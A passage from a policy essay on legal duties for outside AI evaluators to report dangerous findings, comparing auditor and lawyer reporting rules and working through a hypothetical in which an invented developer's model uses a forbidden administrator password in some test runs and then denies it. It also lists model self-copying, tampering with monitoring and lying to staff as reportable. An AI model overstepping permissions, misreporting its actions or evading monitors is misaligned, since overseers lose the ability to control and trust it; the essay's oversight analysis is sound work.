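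Compulsory evaluation doesn't stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Licensing evaluators would help, and so would the standard terms of engagement that Brundage's group recommends to prevent shopping around. Neither has entirely worked for financial audits, where a company like Chancellor could dismiss an auditor that objected and find another.

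Another difficulty with the analogy is that Part 205 and Section 10A deal with people who break the law, while a model that can help design a pathogen may be the product of lawful and careful work. An auditor can look up whether backdating a contract is illegal, but an evaluator often has no such rule to consult, because there's no agreed point at which a model's ability becomes too dangerous.

A legislature can supply some of what is missing by listing the behaviour that must be reported, as California has done for developers. An evaluator could also compare its findings with the developer's published safety policy. If the developer promised that no model would run without monitoring, and one did, the evaluator can report the breach without having to assess catastrophic risk. But a developer can then reduce its exposure by promising less.

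Test results are uncertain too. A model may misread a badly worded instruction, or behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Not every strange result should therefore be treated as an accusation, but uncertainty is a poor reason to keep one from a regulator. Kolt's group want developers to report near misses, and doubtful results can be more informative when combined. If models from three developers all hide the same kind of action, it is less likely that all three results are test artefacts. South African auditors withdrew only 6% of their suspicions, though evaluators would probably withdraw more because their methods are much newer.

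Some findings are dangerous to write down, because a report might explain how to get past a model's safeguards or reveal a training method that rivals could copy. But a first notice needs to give only the model, the kind of danger and how urgent it is. The regulator's staff could read the rest at the developer's offices, as METR's staff do now.

The agency that receives the notice may be unable to act on it. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs secure systems, technical skill, independence, and the authority and resources to act, and that governments will have to develop this new capacity. The FCA was an established regulator with wide powers, yet it mishandled the public's warnings about LCF. Anthropic's draft would give the Commerce Department less power than the FCA had. According to Hashim, the department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model, and the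 court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

Congress could create the reporting duty and the agency's powers together. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, although most of the other measures would take 18 months. If the duty began before the agency had hired anyone to read the reports, they would not prevent a disaster and would mostly be useful afterward as a record of who knew what.

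### What would trigger a report

A threshold of 50 deaths doesn't suit a duty to report, though it may suit a decision to block a model. An evaluator who has just watched a model disable its monitoring can't say how many people that might kill. A list of behaviours is easier to apply, and could include a model copying itself to computers outside the company, tampering with the systems that monitor it, or lying to staff about what it has done.

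Such lists go out of date quickly, so the regulator would need power to change them. Anthropic's draft wouldn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The list would also have to cover behaviour that evaluators deliberately provoke, because that is much of what they find. California excludes such behaviour from its incident reports. To avoid too many reports of routine results, the law could require a report only if the developer already uses the model or plans to release it without fixing the problem.

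A reporting duty would need a separate trigger for misleading safety claims, such as the vague estimate that METR challenged in Anthropic's August report. An evaluator is most like an auditor in these cases, because the company may be giving outsiders the wrong impression and the evidence is in its own documents. The trigger would have to cover statements that mislead without being false.

The law professors who wanted lawyers to notify the SEC proposed a low standard of evidence for reports inside the company and a higher one for reports outside it. A similar rule for evaluators could use a time limit instead of a second standard. An evaluator with a reasonable suspicion would report it to the directors at once, and to the regulator if nobody had resolved it within a set period. The evaluator wouldn't have to decide whether a violation was more likely than not, which may be impossible when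 the evidence is a few dozen runs of a model nobody fully understands.

### Who hears first, and for how long

A developer's safety team will often know better than its directors whether a result is real, so an evaluator should be able to ask the team straight away. The danger is that the directors never hear about the result. Sending the same short notice to the head of safety and a board committee on the same day would take only a few minutes of the directors' time, and the evaluator would not have to judge whether management's response was good enough.

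The committee is useful only to the extent that it is independent. Spiegel's audit committee sided with the controlling shareholder against the company's lawyers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so directors there might also have to defy a controlling shareholder to act on a report. It makes sense for evaluators to report internally first, but at a company like Meta the duty should not end there.

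Part 205 gives the company a "reasonable time" to respond, and Section 10A lets the early stages take as long as is practicable. Under either rule, a dispute about a test could continue after the model is released. Brundage's group warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems. A fixed limit of perhaps ten business days would be better, ending sooner if the developer releases the model or gives it wider access inside the company. If the evaluator still can't tell what happened by then, it can report that.

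### Who hears outside, and what they may pass on

No existing American recipient is ideal by the four qualities that Kolt's group lists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has staff who test models, but its access depends on agreements with the developers. The White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman whose account Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

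The task force has senior members and the president's attention, but it is not independent of him. A developer on bad terms with the administration might fear how officials would use a report, and an evaluator might hesitate to give them one. The regulator in the three bills would also be part of the executive branch, so Congress would have to find other ways to protect it from political pressure.

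Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be the best recipients of reports in their own fields. But an evaluator in a hurry shouldn't have to work out which agency to contact, so a single office could take the first notice and forward it, as South Africa's audit regulator does with reports of continuing irregularities.

The office would have to keep reports secret, and the law could exempt them from public-records requests, as Rule 10A-1 does for reports to the SEC. But there is good reason to share some of their contents with other developers, because the same flaw may exist in several companies' models, unlike false sales figures, which are of little use to a company's competitors. Kolt's group proposes sharing information about risks only with developers that contribute their own, and reserving commercially sensitive details for the government.

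### Protection for evaluators, and penalties

Evaluators would need at least the protection from private lawsuits that Section 10A gives auditors, because a notice that delays a major release could cost the developer a great deal of money. Brundage's group favour "safe harbors" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, designed to leave careless auditors liable. That condition is sensible, but protection should not depend on the finding turning out to be right, because evaluators would then wait to report until they were sure.

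Losing access is a bigger threat for an evaluator than a lawsuit, and Section 10A does not protect auditors from losing a client. The closest protection is Form 8-K, in which a company has to say publicly why its auditor left. Similarly, the law could require a developer that dismissed an evaluator or cut its access to explain why to the regulator within a few days, and could let the evaluator reply. It could also forbid changes to an evaluator's access while a report was unresolved. These measures would be quicker than a retaliation claim, since Sanford Wadler waited nearly six years for a result that was still partly unresolved.

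The threat of prison, which South Africa and Australia use for auditors, might drive people out of AI evaluation, which is a small and young profession. A fine large enough to deter Accenture could close a nonprofit evaluator. Losing a licence would hurt both kinds of organisation, and Brundage's group want a body modelled on the PCAOB to have the power to withdraw one. Such a body could also inspect evaluators' files at random. Otherwise it would learn that an evaluator had failed to report something only after an accident or a leak, much as the SEC does with lawyers.

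It would be unfair to punish an evaluator today for missing something a developer had hidden. Brundage's group grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, which they equate with the best current practice, evaluators depend heavily on what the company gives them. Only at the fourth, which isn't yet feasible, could evaluators rule out serious deception by the company. But an evaluator that sees a warning sign and decides not to ask about it is behaving as KPMG did at Spiegel, and a duty that left this unpunished would reward it.

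### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under the White House accord, developers hire their own auditors. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That forbids bonuses for favorable results, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more agreeable evaluator the following year.

This problem is worse for AI evaluators than for ordinary auditors because they have fewer clients. An evaluator that worked for all six signatories of the accord, for equal fees, would lose about 17% of its fees if it offended one of them, compared with 0.1% for an audit firm with 1,000 equal clients. Concern for its reputation therefore gives the evaluator much less reason to stand up to any of them.

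A regulator could collect a levy from developers and assign evaluators to them, so developers couldn't choose their own. Donors could fund evaluators, as they do at METR, but they can't guarantee access. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act wouldn't need the developer's money or goodwill, but they would depend on Congress for their budget and on the administration for their independence. The government would also have to recruit enough people with rare skills at government salaries.

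### One finding under three rules

Suppose Okoro's next assignment is at Larkfield, an invented developer that plans to release a new model on Monday 29 March 2027. Her team tells the model to move customer records between two databases and not to use the administrator's password. In seven of 200 runs, the model uses the password and then writes in its final summary that it didn't. The team finishes checking the logs on Monday 1 March.

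Larkfield's head of safety calls this a test artefact. One of the files the model had to read contained the password and an old note telling staff to use it, so the model had conflicting instructions. That could explain why the model used the password, but it is a poorer explanation of why the model denied using it.

Larkfield deletes the note, repeats the test 50 times and sees no concealment. This doesn't establish that the deletion worked, because at the original concealment rate of 3.5%, the chance of 50 clean runs in a row would be 0.965 to the power of 50, or about 17%. Larkfield would need 85 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Real offices have many old notes, and even 85 clean runs would show only that the model behaves well when nobody leaves such a note in its files.

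Part 205, Section 10A and the British rule were written for other cases, so each needs adapting to this one. Suppose the law treats a model's concealment of a forbidden action as reportable, even when it happens in a test, and Larkfield has a board safety committee.

Under a design based on Part 205, Okoro has to report only if any competent evaluator acting reasonably would conclude that a serious danger was reasonably likely. Larkfield could argue that she has no duty because a competent evaluator might accept its artefact explanation. If she reports, she tells the head of safety first and gives the company a reasonable time to respond. She can stop if the committee has agreed to an outside review and the reviewer considers the artefact explanation arguable. Otherwise she goes to the committee, perhaps on 15 March, and her duty ends there.

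A duty based on Section 10A starts earlier, because seven suspicious runs are enough to require the evaluator to investigate. The evaluator must then make sure the committee knows as soon as practicable, say by 8 March. The regulator is told only if the danger is serious, Larkfield hasn't dealt with it, and that failure would justify the evaluator issuing a critical assessment or resigning. Larkfield can avoid this by blocking the model's access to the password and testing the change properly. If Larkfield refuses and the evaluator concludes on Friday 19 March that these conditions are met, it sends its formal report to the board on Monday 22 March, and Larkfield has until Tuesday to notify the regulator. If Larkfield doesn't, the evaluator must do so by Wednesday, five days before the release.

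This timetable could easily slip. If the evaluator were still repeating tests on 29 March, it would have reached no conclusion and so would have no duty to report to the regulator. An auditor in that position can delay the accounts, but Okoro could delay the model's release only if the law required her signature for it.

Under the British design, her team has to report once it reasonably believes that something may be wrong and may matter to the regulator. It could send a notice on Wednesday 3 March, before Larkfield has repeated anything. The team could pass on the company's later explanation, but that explanation wouldn't cancel the duty.

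| | Part 205 design | Section 10A design | British design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head of safety** | 1 March: the seven runs, if the duty applies | 1 March: the seven runs | About 3 March, unless the evaluator doubts the company's integrity |
| **Board committee** | About 15 March, if the response is inadequate; it may never see the evidence if an outside reviewer finds the explanation arguable | By 8 March: the seven runs and Larkfield's explanation | No date set, because the duty is to the regulator |
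| **Regulator** | Nothing, unless Okoro chooses to tell it | 23 or 24 March: the unresolved danger, perhaps only in Larkfield's summary | 3 March: the suspicion and the evidence so far |
| **If Larkfield fixes the model by 19 March** | Nobody outside has to know | Nobody outside has to know | The regulator already knows |
| **If it really was an artefact** | Little time lost | The directors have heard a false alarm | The regulator has heard a false alarm |

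The British design takes some hours of the regulator's time if Larkfield is right, but if Larkfield is wrong, it gives the regulator nearly four weeks to ask for the logs and find out whether other developers' models do the same thing. The Section 10A design gives the regulator less than a week, and only if the evaluator decides in time.

Requiring a second report, as South Africa does, would improve on the British design because Okoro's team would have to say whether it still believed its suspicion. But South Africa's 30-day deadline would be too late here. Counted from 3 March, it would fall on 2 April, four days after the release.
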